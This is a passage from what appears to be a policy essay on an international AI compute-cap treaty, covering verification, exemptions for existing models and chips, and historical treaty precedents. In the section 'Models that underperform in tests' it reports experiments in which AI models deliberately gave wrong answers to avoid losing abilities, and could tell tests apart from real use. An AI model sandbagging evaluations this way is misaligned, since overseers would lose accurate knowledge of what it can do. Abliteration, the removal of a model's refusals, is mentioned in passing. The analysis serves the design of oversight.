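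Investors compared the published figures with the contract and sued in London. In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the judge accepted their reading of the adjustment clause and declined to rule on their alternative claim that Argentina had produced the figures in bad faith (Picken, 2023). He awarded them about €1.33 billion, with interest from December 2014 (Brick Court Chambers, *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion*, 2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, more than ten years after the switch (39 Essex Chambers, *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities*, 2024).

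A treaty laboratory will have to replace its tests from time to time. It should run the old and new tests side by side for at least a year, and no single party should be able to end the old series. The treaty should also allow the parties to correct a figure without proving that anyone acted in bad faith.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let rich countries meet some of their targets by buying credits from projects in poorer ones. Many of the credits came from chemical plants that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste when making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The mechanism counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

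Destroying HFC-23 was cheap, so a plant could profit by producing more of it. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, with HFC-23 waste at 1.5% of output, can destroy 150 tonnes of the gas and earn about 1.8 million credits. If it lets the waste rise to 3%, it earns 3.5 million. At €10 a credit, the higher waste rate brings in an extra €17.5 million a year.

To prevent some of this, the rules limited creditable waste to 3% of refrigerant output, and creditable output to what the plant had produced in the past. But in 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch went through the plants' own monitoring reports and found that some had produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The mechanism's board later reduced the creditable waste rate to 1%, and the European Union stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market from May 2013.

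The plants could have measured every tonne correctly and still earned credits for gas they would not otherwise have made. An auditor checking the meters would have approved the reports. CDM Watch found the pattern by comparing how the plants behaved with and without the incentive.

An AI developer could also influence an index without reporting anything false, by focusing its research on improvements that the treaty's tests don't measure, such as better use of compute when a model is running. The laboratory would then correctly find little improvement in training efficiency.

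### Models that underperform in tests

An AI model may behave differently when someone tests it. In 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Some of the models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers. The setting was contrived, but a treaty that tightens limits when a score passes a threshold would create a similar one.

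Other experiments in 2025 found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, but not as well as people could.

Companies could also train their models to underperform in tests of their ability to do AI research. The AI Futures Project, whose domestic proposal would tighten compute limits as models improve, warns of this and suggests two checks. Inspectors could fine-tune the model on research tasks, on the theory that a model with a hidden ability will improve suspiciously fast. Automated auditors could also read all of the company's AI research and look for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

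The group thinks these checks would probably detect the deception. They seem much stronger against a company than against a government, which could give inspectors a different model from the one it uses.

### Why the FLOP count leaves room for dispute

Inspectors can count chips and their running hours more easily than the operations the chips perform. At the chip speed implied by MIRI's figures, 400 H100s running for 30 days perform about 10^24 FLOP at half their maximum speed, and about 6 × 10^23 at 30%. Chips often wait for data or for one another, so a developer could plausibly claim either figure. An inspector would need records from inside the data centre to tell whether the run had reached the cap.

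The parties could also disagree about which operations belong to a run. Even if they agreed on how to treat fine-tuning and synthetic data, they might disagree on how to count abandoned attempts or work repeated after a crash.

A developer can also move some of the work elsewhere. The AI Futures Project describes how a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model and send back the best results. The records would show this as ordinary customer use. The company could also train on logs of real customers' conversations. The group proposes that companies agree to do neither, but an auditor would then have to trace where the training data came from as well as count the compute.

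### What the checks would catch

Several independent measures make a lie harder to sustain, as Cavallo's index showed, but they help less if they all depend on the same source. Three research groups that estimate efficiency from the same companies' published models would all miss a method those companies kept secret. Supermarkets also have to show customers their prices, but developers don't have to show anyone their training recipes.

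Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on the answers, which would make it look more capable than it is. But secrecy does little to stop underperformance, because a model can fail questions it has never seen. Underperformance is the larger danger when a high score leads to a lower cap.

How much auditors can see depends on their access. The AI Futures Project describes a range from sending a company a list of questions, as METR did for its risk report, to placing auditors inside the company with an employee's access to its systems. Devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic could check how it uses its compute, though they might expose customers' data. The group also suggests using AI systems as auditors, because their memory can be wiped after the inspection. It expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than a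 single government would have choosing them.

Whistleblowers could report what auditors don't see. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check how American companies divide their compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. A reward would help, but only if someone with a conscience or a grievance knew about the misreporting. It would help much less with a state programme, where telling a foreign inspector could count as treason. Argentina silenced most of its critics with threats of fines and prison, even though they were only publishing price estimates.

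The less likely inspectors are to catch a lie, the larger the penalty has to be. In the two-period example, a developer that uses the method and hides it earns $200 million more than one that deposits it. To make hiding unprofitable, the fine has to exceed $1 billion if inspectors have a 20% chance of catching the developer, and $10 billion if they have a 2% chance.

Governments are harder to punish. The IMF demanded better GDP statistics from Argentina in June 2011, censured it in February 2013 and got the new figures in March 2014. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a cap left unchanged during a dispute that long would become about 20 times too loose.

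The parties could also pay for disclosure, much as the planner in Freixas and colleagues' model can pay a bigger bonus in the first period. Suppose that hiding the method carries a 20% risk of a $500 million fine. Hiding it is then worth $200 million on average, the same as holding it back for a year. A payment of slightly more than $100 million would make depositing the recipe the best choice. The payment shouldn't include permission to train a larger model, because that would defeat the purpose of the cap. Developers might split one improvement into several to collect more than one payment, so the laboratory should pay for the total gain over a period. Payment would also do little to persuade a government that wanted the method for military reasons.

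### Efficiency gains that are never disclosed

All these measures work best when a false claim leaves some trace. A developer may leave none if it never publishes or deposits a better method and uses it only in hidden training runs. The laboratory also couldn't measure that method, because it would never receive it.

The parties can limit how much any of them gains by hiding its progress if they use a trigger that no party can influence, such as the date. For example, the treaty could cut the cap at least threefold each year and let the laboratory's result make the cut larger but never smaller. If the true gain were sixfold a year and every party hid its progress, the cap would be eight times too high after three years, compared with 216 times without the minimum cut.

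The minimum would also weaken the ratchet effect. A developer that disclosed a threefold gain would face the same cap as one that disclosed nothing, so it would lose nothing by being honest. Developers would still have a reason to hide any gain above threefold.

The drawback is that the cap might fall faster than it should. If a research ban worked and efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, cutting the cap threefold each year would leave it eight times too tight after three years. Developers would then want to prove that progress had slowed, but the parties couldn't easily distinguish a real slowdown from progress kept secret. The parties might reasonably accept a smaller minimum cut only if auditors had long-term access to the laboratories doing the research, and not because of low test results alone.

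## Deciding what happens to existing models and chips

When a cap falls, some models that developers trained legally end up above it. Suppose the cap drops from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 January, and a company trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP the previous spring. The treaty has to specify whether the company may keep selling or improving the model, and for how long. The same problem arises with chips when the parties lower the size above which owners must declare a cluster. Grandfathering means exempting models or chips that existed before the new limit.

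Whether existing models should stay in use after a cap is lowered depends on why it was lowered. An indexed cut only offsets better training methods, so a year-old model can stay in use without giving anyone an ability that the new cap rules out. A model trained just before the cut is an exception, because it combines the old cap with the new methods. But if the parties lowered the cap because it had been too high from the start, the models above the new cap may be the ones they wanted to prevent. A treaty could exempt old models automatically after an indexed cut and have inspectors examine them one by one after a correction of this kind.

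### Four rules for an old model

| Rule | What the owner may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Use it, sell it and keep training it | More training can turn it into a model the cap forbids |
| Exemption with an end date | The same, until the date | Nothing the owner does can bring the model under the cap |
| Use without further training | Run it and sell it unchanged | The owner can't repair faults |
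| Withdrawal | Nothing | Nobody can recall a published model |

The EU's AI Act gives existing models a transition period with a fixed end date. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models had to comply from the start. The EU seems not to have changed that end date. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff, so it apparently didn't consider the two extra years a strong enough reason to release the model sooner.

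An end date on the exemption for existing models suits the AI Act because the Act's duties are largely documents, tests and procedures, which a developer can add later. A developer can't reduce the compute it has already used to train a model, so under a compute cap an end date is a delayed ban. The delay gives customers time to switch to another model, but there may not be one as good. In today's market a two-year-old model is usually obsolete. If a strict cap prevented anyone from training a better one, the old model would still be valuable when its exemption ran out, and its owner would lobby for an extension.

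Miotti's draft goes furthest because it bans possessing or using a model above the cap as well as training one. Read literally, it would require withdrawing GPT-4 and every larger model.

### MIRI's limit on later training

MIRI chose a version of the third rule. People could keep using models from before the agreement and train them further, within MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count any further training of these models as post-training, so a single run could add at most 2.5% to the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only this one bans post-training above a set amount of compute.

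*Thomson* (2026) reports the compute used to continue training existing models. The larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the smaller one 1.6 × 10^23, so both exceeded the limit of 10^23. Adjusting the values of two other models took only 5.1 × 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A drafter who wanted to permit repairs like these but not new abilities could therefore set the limit a hundred times lower, at 10^21 FLOP.

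Harmful changes can take even less compute. The same project tested abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. The trial ran for fifteen minutes on eight chips and used less than 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Any limit that allows repairs would also allow this, so a limit on later training can hold back new abilities but does little to prevent misuse of those a model already has.

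MIRI's limit also has two gaps. First, it applies to each run separately, and the definitions don't combine successive runs on the same model. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP to a model through a hundred runs just under that size. The treaty should count all the training a model has received since the agreement began. Second, the main cap could fall while this limit stays at 10^23 FLOP. If the cap is cut threefold each year, it drops below 10^23 after 2.1 years, and developers could then legally put more compute into an old model than into a new one.

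The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish new models from old ones differently. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirteen times MIRI's limit.

Outsiders can't always tell which models are new. When the EU began enforcing its AI rules in August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, found that OpenAI had published a summary of the training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be legal if Sol is a slightly modified version of Luna, but AIAL couldn't establish whether that was the case. A treaty should require developers to declare which earlier model each new one comes from.

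### Listing the exempt models by name

The longer governments take to agree on a cap, the more models they will have to exempt. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and there seems to be no newer count at that level. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 at about the same time, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave at least 324 above 10^23. The number above 10^24 has surely grown since, partly because even small models now pass it. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-8B, which can run on a good home computer, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, predicted between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

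Parties to the treaty may also disagree about which existing models exceed the cap. Epoch AI considers its best compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. A model estimated at 5 × 10^23 FLOP could easily be above or below a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 avoided this kind of argument by naming the ships each country could keep. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists 18 American battleships and battlecruisers, 22 British and 10 Japanese. With a few exceptions, the three countries had to dispose of all their others, including those still under construction. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to disarm these ships and eighteen months to finish disposing of them, by sinking them, breaking them up or, in one case per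 country, keeping a disarmed hull as a target. Britain was allowed to keep the 41,200-ton *Hood*, although no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Negotiating a list can require concessions. Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that the original American proposal would have scrapped. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States finish two ships under construction and let Britain build two new ones, though both had to scrap older ships in exchange.

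The 1922 rules for the surviving ships resemble MIRI's limit on later training. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions it could not change the side armour or the main guns. The treaty limited the purpose of the work as well as the amount. A compute treaty could similarly reserve part of the post-training allowance for fixing security flaws.

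Navies could generally replace a ship when it was twenty years old. Model weights don't wear out, so an exemption for a model has no natural end. The treaty could list each exempt model with a digital fingerprint of its weights, and ban every other model above the cap. Even a small fix would change the fingerprint, so developers would need a quick way to register updates.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

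The developer of a closed model can switch off access for all its customers in a day, although inspectors would still have to check that it had deleted its own copies. The developer of an open model can't cut off access, because it doesn't know who has copies and the copies work without its servers. Users can also modify an open model freely, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, so inspectors might not recognise it from its fingerprint.

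Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year or less. Enforcing the withdrawal of a published model would therefore mean searching people's homes. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments can't feasibly stop people from using published models but can stop them from making large modifications, which need many chips.

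Governments could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. Most law-abiding users would give up the models, but anyone planning to misuse one would keep a copy. Withdrawing only closed models would also make little sense. Since January 2026 the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, so the ban would remove the models that companies can monitor and leave slightly weaker ones that nobody can monitor. Withdrawal seems worth attempting only for a closed model that has turned out to be dangerous. If the parties want to keep that option, they have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models near the cap.

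### Old power plants that outlived the rules

Exempting existing facilities with no end date can keep them in use longer, as happened under American clean air law. From 1970, the law imposed strict federal standards on new power plants, while most existing ones faced looser state rules. Legislators expected the old plants to close eventually. But the standards made new plants more expensive, so owners had a reason to keep the old ones running, and many coal plants operated for decades longer than expected.

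The economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 electric utilities and reported in 1993 that regulation had significantly increased the age of the utilities' plants. They did not find that the ageing had significantly raised emissions. They estimated that emissions would have been much higher without regulation, so the law still worked, though the exemption weakened it.

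An old plant lost its exemption if the owner modified it in a way that increased pollution, but routine maintenance didn't count. Owners and regulators spent years in court over which changes were routine maintenance. In 2012 James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that stricter enforcement had led owners to invest less in their old plants, with no clear effect on emissions. A limit in FLOP is easier to apply than a phrase like "routine maintenance", but developers might similarly avoid useful repairs for fear of losing an exemption.

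The incentive to keep old models could be stronger than it was for power plants. A utility could still build a new plant if it paid for the pollution controls, but a newcomer could not legally train a competing model above the cap, however much it spent. The owners of closed exempt models would be protected from new competitors, and they might lobby against raising the cap.

### Chips in clusters that become too large

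If the parties reduced MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to eight, anyone with an unmonitored cluster of 12 would exceed the new limit without having added any chips.

The mildest response is registration. MIRI's draft requires governments to report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, and to update the register at least every 90 days. The largest owners would be easy to register, since five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each reduction in the limit would add many smaller owners, who are harder to find.

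**Consolidation** means moving chips into monitored facilities, which the draft requires within the same 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The parties could consolidate chips once, but probably not repeatedly. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, they would have to halve the permitted cluster size every three months to keep up, and each reduction would be due before the 120 days allowed for the previous one had ended.

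**Buying the chips** would reduce opposition from owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so buying out 10,000 owners with twelve chips each would cost about $3.75 billion at that price. American governments have to pay compensation anyway when they take private property for public use. The treaty should use the price from a date before the announcement, or people will buy chips to sell to the government.

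**Destruction** offers the most security. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought good monitoring would be enough. Their draft still requires inspectors to be present whenever AI chips are destroyed. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, which prevents a government from hiding chips by reporting them as scrap.

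Registering small clusters early looks like the best preparation. If everyone with eight or more H100s had to register from the first day, governments wouldn't have to search for these clusters when the limit later fell to eight. MIRI's draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor sales at this level. It also forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid the first consolidation, and a treaty should apply the same ban from the moment anyone proposes a lower limit. Otherwise the owner of twelve chips could divide them between two buildings to stay under the new limit.

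### The dispute over fissile stocks

Exempting what already exists favours whoever has the most of it. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, but left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, which had already made more than they needed, wanted to ban only future production. Pakistan argued that this would make India's advantage permanent. Because the conference decides by consensus, Pakistan has been able to block negotiations since 2009, and there is still no treaty. Pakistan gives the existing stocks as its objection, but the members have also quarrelled over other subjects, which may have contributed to the deadlock.

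A compute treaty that exempted existing chips and models would invite the same complaint, since the United States probably has most of the world's AI compute. The exemption for models might bother China less, because it has strong models of its own and anyone can use the open ones. Countries with few chips and no advanced models would be closer to Pakistan's position.

MIRI proposes letting countries keep their existing chips but monitoring old and new chips under the same rules. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the total. Countries would still have unequal stocks, but a large stock would be worth less if its owner couldn't use it for a forbidden training run.

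### The rush before a known date

If developers know when a cap will be lowered, they have a reason to train models just before that date. Similarly, many American truck buyers bought early to get older engines before stricter engine standards took effect in 2007, and sales dropped afterward.

Suppose again that the cap falls from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 January because efficiency has tripled over the year. A run at the cap on 31 December has effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, measured by the methods available at the start of that year, while a run at the new cap on 1 January has only 10^24. If the treaty exempts existing models, nobody can legally train a model that matches the December one until about the following December.

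At the chip speed implied by MIRI's figures, a developer with 1,000 H100s needs about 12 days to use 10^24 FLOP, and one with 10,000 needs little more than a day. The table shows how many models each could train at the old cap under different rules.

| Rule | With 1,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule, in the last 90 days | 7 | 77 |
| Ten days' notice of the cut | 0 | 8 |
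| Runs may finish if they start before the cut | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| The same, with 30 days to finish | 2 | 25 |
| At most 2 × 10^24 FLOP each for such runs in the last 90 days | 2 | 2 |

**Short notice** stops the smaller developer but not the larger one, and it works only if the cut is a surprise. With a yearly schedule, everybody knows the date and direction of the change even if the laboratory hasn't published the exact figure.

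**Counting runs by their start date** protects an honest developer whose run is half finished on 1 January, but it is easy to abuse. The smaller developer could start twenty runs on 31 December, do almost nothing on each, and then complete them one after another until late August. A 30-day deadline would limit this. Inspectors could also hold each run to the code, data and compute declared beforehand, so that the developer couldn't switch to better methods halfway through. At MIRI's cap, counting only finished runs as old would be simpler, since runs of that size are cheap and a developer that knows the date can plan around it.

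**A limit on total compute** treats both developers alike, provided companies can't multiply their allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But it reduces the number of December models without weakening the best of them, and an owner who can copy a model needs only one. Setting the limit at zero would just make both the cut and the rush happen 90 days earlier.

Smaller, more frequent cuts would reduce the incentive to rush training before a cut. With monthly cuts of about 9%, a developer would gain only about 10% in effective compute by training the day before a cut instead of the day it takes effect. The parties could calculate these cuts from the yearly measurement, without testing every month. A limit on total compute could then be a backup for the occasional large correction.

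The biggest change in the limit would come when the treaty took effect, because there was no cap before it. In 1922, the naval powers dealt with a similar problem by backdating the Washington Naval Treaty's ten-year pause in building battleships to 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. That was almost three months before they signed the treaty and 21 months before it took effect. A compute treaty could likewise exempt only models finished before negotiations opened. That would work for closed models, but a developer could publish a newer model's weights before the treaty took effect, and nobody could then withdraw them. Governments would need to ban such releases on the day they opened the talks.

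## Judging whether an adjustable cap will hold

Even if the parties agree on all these rules, an adjustable cap can fail, either because governments leave the treaty or because they stay in it while the cap no longer restrains anyone. Either failure can follow from a renegotiation crisis, in which the parties dispute a change to a limit and at least one threatens to leave or ignore the treaty. No compute cap has been through such a crisis, so a reviewer has to rely on theories of treaty design and on how other agreements fared.

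### The case for flexible treaties

Governments often sign a treaty without knowing who will gain most from it. In the model in Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), they can either bind themselves permanently or sign a shorter agreement, see how it works, and then renegotiate how they divide the gains. The more uncertain the gains are, the more valuable a planned renegotiation is, because a government stuck with an unexpectedly bad deal is tempted to break it. Renegotiation is less valuable if unrelated events hide the treaty's effects, since the parties then learn little.

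Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years and regular review conferences. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* later tested a similar theory on a random sample of agreements and found that governments use end dates more when uncertainty is greater. This is weaker evidence than a finding that treaties with end dates last longer, because it shows only what governments choose.

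An AI cap fits part of this model well, since nobody knows whether the United States or China would lose more from it. But the parties might learn slowly, because a year without a disaster could mean either that the cap had worked or that the danger was never there. Koremenos also assumes that renegotiation reflects only what the parties have learned, not changes in their bargaining power. This assumption fits an AI cap badly, because one party could double its stock of chips over a few years.

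Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study escape clauses in trade agreements. Governments sometimes face sudden pressure at home to protect an industry. An escape clause lets them suspend their obligations for a while, at a price, and then return. Suppose that future cooperation is worth 10 points to a government, and that it can gain a certain number of points this year by exceeding a limit:

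| Gain from exceeding the limit | If escape costs 6 | If escape costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Complies | Complies |
| 8 | Pays and later returns | Complies |
| 15 | Pays and later returns | Leaves |

If the price of using the clause is 12, a government loses less by leaving than by using it, so a big enough shock ends the agreement. If the price is 1, no government would leave, but governments would use the clause so often that the limit would mean little.

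The trade record suggests that countries avoid a burdensome escape clause when they have an easier alternative. Under GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate its trading partners or face retaliation. Countries used the clause 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used antidumping rules, an easier way to keep out imports, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Similarly, if a compute treaty had a burdensome escape clause but exempted medical research without conditions, countries would probably label a lot of training as medical research.

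Rosendorff and Milner point out that several arms control treaties had no clause for temporary escape, and suggest that domestic pressure matters less in arms control because interest groups are less organised. An AI cap looks more like trade, because a few rich companies would lobby over every change. Their model fits an AI cap less well in assuming that countries are identical and that a breach ends when the country returns to the rules. A government can remove a tariff after three years, but an AI model trained during an escape would still exist afterwards. The penalty for using the escape clause would therefore have to reflect lasting harm. The treaty could, for example, require the party to switch off a tenth of its declared chips for six months, under inspection, and to keep the new AI model in a guarded data centre.

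### Why renegotiation can make things worse

Governments have more reason to fight over a treaty's terms when the treaty will last. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that each hold out for a better deal before they start cooperating. If they care a lot about the future, they can enforce a deal more easily, because each has more to lose from retaliation. But they also hold out longer, because the winner gets better terms for years.

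In one of his examples, both states discount the future by 10% a year, and the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is one year. By the same formula, halving the rate to 5% doubles the delay to two years.

Fearon's model assumes that both states suffer while they hold out. Once a compute cap is in place, a state that prefers the current cap would lose nothing by waiting, so the delay could be longer. Indexing the cap would avoid a dispute every year, but governments would then dispute the formula. Both sides would have good reason to hold out over it, because after ten years a cap that falls sixfold a year is about 1,000 times lower than one that falls threefold.

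Rosendorff and Milner answer that escape clauses make the first agreement easier to reach, because no government is bound by its terms in every circumstance. This works best when governments can't tell who will need the clause, but in AI, the state with the most spare chips could probably guess who will.

Deadlines might help if the parties believe in them. Fearon describes how the key concessions in the 1960s trade talks came only just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired in 1967, while deadlines negotiators set for themselves had little effect. A default cut on a fixed date would be more like the expiry of legal authority.

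Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, uses models of climate agreements and finds another drawback of frequent renegotiation. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others expect it to accept a smaller allowance. Countries foresee this and invest less before the talks. If investment falls far enough, a series of short agreements can leave everybody worse off than no agreement. Longer agreements reduce the problem but require governments to set limits for decades they know little about. Harstad relies on theory partly because there have been only two global climate agreements to observe.

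For AI, the comparable investments would be safety research and products that need little training compute. A country that had made them could live with a tight cap, so its rivals would push for one. A country with many idle chips, however, could claim that a tight cap hurts it more. Governments might therefore arrive at each review with too little safety research and too many chips. The effect should be weaker than in Harstad's model, where each country gets its own limit, because a single cap can't be tightened only for the country that prepared.

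A change in relative power can be even harder to bargain over. War destroys some of what states are fighting over, so a deal could leave both better off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that they fight anyway because a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to honour today's deal later. If power shifts quickly enough, the declining state may prefer to fight now.

The same logic applies to leaving a treaty, though that is much less drastic than war. Suppose a treaty is worth 12 points a year to two states together. The leading state could leave now and get 7 points a year for five years, 35 in total. If it stays, its rival will catch up within a year and then let it have only 3 points a year. Even if the rival gives the leader all 12 points this year, the leader gets only 24 over the five years (12 + 4 × 3), so it leaves. Both would prefer a deal that gave the leader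 7.5 points every year, but the rival would have no reason to keep to it after catching up.

This theory fits AI well if a short burst of unrestricted training could produce a decisive lead, but less well if a rival could copy the result in a few months. Powell also describes concessions that strengthen the state receiving them. A higher compute cap could easily be one, since the rival would use the models that the extra compute let it train.

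But shifts in power don't always break a treaty. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, argues that the naval treaties let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States gracefully, by calling the result parity. The two countries were bitter naval rivals in 1927 but faced common threats by 1936. The same system could not satisfy Japan, however.

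### One cap and two states

Suppose a cap is due to fall from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A cautious state wants the cut and an eager state doesn't. The table gives invented values for what each outcome is worth to them per year:

| Outcome | Cautious state | Eager state |
|---|---|---|
| Cap falls to 3 × 10^23 | 10 | 2 |
| Cap stays at 10^24 | 4 | 8 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 |

Each state can block a departure from the default. The cautious state gets 10 points a year and the eager state gets 2 if the cap falls by default, compared with 4 for the cautious state and 8 for the eager state if it stays. Both states are better off than without a treaty in either case, so neither leaves. The choice of default only moves six points a year from one state to the other.

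Now suppose the eager state builds more data centres, and being free of the treaty becomes worth 5 points a year to it. If the cap still falls by default, the eager state gets only 2 points by staying, so it prefers to leave. The cautious state would then drop from 10 points to 0. It has better options:

- It can agree to cancel the cut, which gives it 4 points and the eager state 8.
- It can let the cut go ahead and compensate the eager state with slightly more than 3 points, perhaps in the form of chips or money. It keeps almost 7.
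- It can agree to a smaller cut. If the values change evenly with each proportional change in the cap, a cap of about 5.5 × 10^23 gives the cautious state 7 points and the eager state 5.

A treaty with only a yes-or-no vote on the cut would rule out both better compromises. But if threats to leave bring compensation, the eager state has a reason to exaggerate how much it values freedom, and the cautious state can't easily tell whether that freedom is worth 5 points to its rival or only 1.

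A penalty for leaving could help too. Leaving gains the eager state 3 points a year, which is 12 over four years or 30 over ten, ignoring discounting. A one-off penalty of 20 points would therefore stop a government that cared only about the next four years, but not one that planned ten years ahead.

If the cap stays by default, the eager state has no reason to leave, since it gets 8 points inside the treaty and 5 outside. The cautious state loses under this default, and loses more as algorithms improve. If each further missed cut lowers its payoff by 3 points, it gets 4 in the first year, 1 in the second and −2 in the third. It would then leave if having no treaty were still worth 0 to it, but would stay, though dissatisfied, if having no treaty were worth −6. The value could be that low because a state that fears dangerous models gains little by freeing its rival to train anything it likes.

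The threat to leave is therefore more useful to the state that is eager to train larger models. A cap that stays by default may keep both members for many years while restraining them less and less. A cap that falls by default keeps serving its purpose but is more likely to drive the eager state out. For a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models, the falling default still seems better if the parties can compensate the loser or phase in a large cut.

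### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had careful rules for changing national limits, and Russia left it anyway. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By the end of 1995 the parties had got rid of about 50,000 weapons, and they inspected one another throughout.

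**Revising national holdings.** The members of each alliance divided its total among themselves. A country could later raise its share, with 90 days' notice, if others in its alliance lowered theirs to make room. The other alliance didn't have to consent, because the alliance's total stayed the same. No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total, or 13,300 tanks.

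Shares could also pass to new states. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successors divided its allowance of 13,150 tanks in May 1992, with 6,400 going to Russia and 4,080 to Ukraine. The treaty took effect later that year.

Separate limits for the northern and southern flanks were harder to change. Russia asked for relief from them in 1993 and then went to war in Chechnya, on the southern flank. Russia exceeded the limits when they became binding in November 1995. In May 1996, the parties agreed to shrink the flank zone and give Russia until 1999 to comply. This kept Russia in the treaty, but it also showed that a large enough member could break a limit first and negotiate afterwards.

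**The adaptation agreement.** The trading rule couldn't fix the treaty's division of countries into two groups. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991, and when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, the treaty still counted them in the eastern group. In November 1999 the 30 parties signed an agreement in Istanbul that replaced the group limits with national and territorial ones. Countries could still trade allowances. If others made matching cuts, a country could also raise its tank limit between five-yearly conferences by 40 tanks or by a fifth, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 150.

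All 30 parties had to ratify the agreement. NATO members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia considered the withdrawals a separate matter. It ratified the agreement in 2004, but no NATO member ever did, so the agreement never entered into force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO that year without any CFE limits, because they weren't parties to the original treaty and it had no procedure for adding new ones.

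**Suspension and withdrawal.** Russia called an emergency conference in June 2007, which failed. It suspended its participation on 12 December 2007, although the treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension, and stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. The United States and its allies kept sending Russia their own data until 2011. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015, gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left on 7 November 2023. NATO's members in the treaty then suspended it too.

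The default fits the theory closely, because the old limits stayed until everyone ratified the new ones, and NATO's members could accept the old limits while they waited. But Russia also objected to NATO's enlargement and to American plans for missile defence, which were outside the treaty, and its total holdings were generally below its national limits. An easier procedure might have removed one grievance and still not kept Russia in the treaty until its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

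### Whether an AI treaty would survive domestic politics

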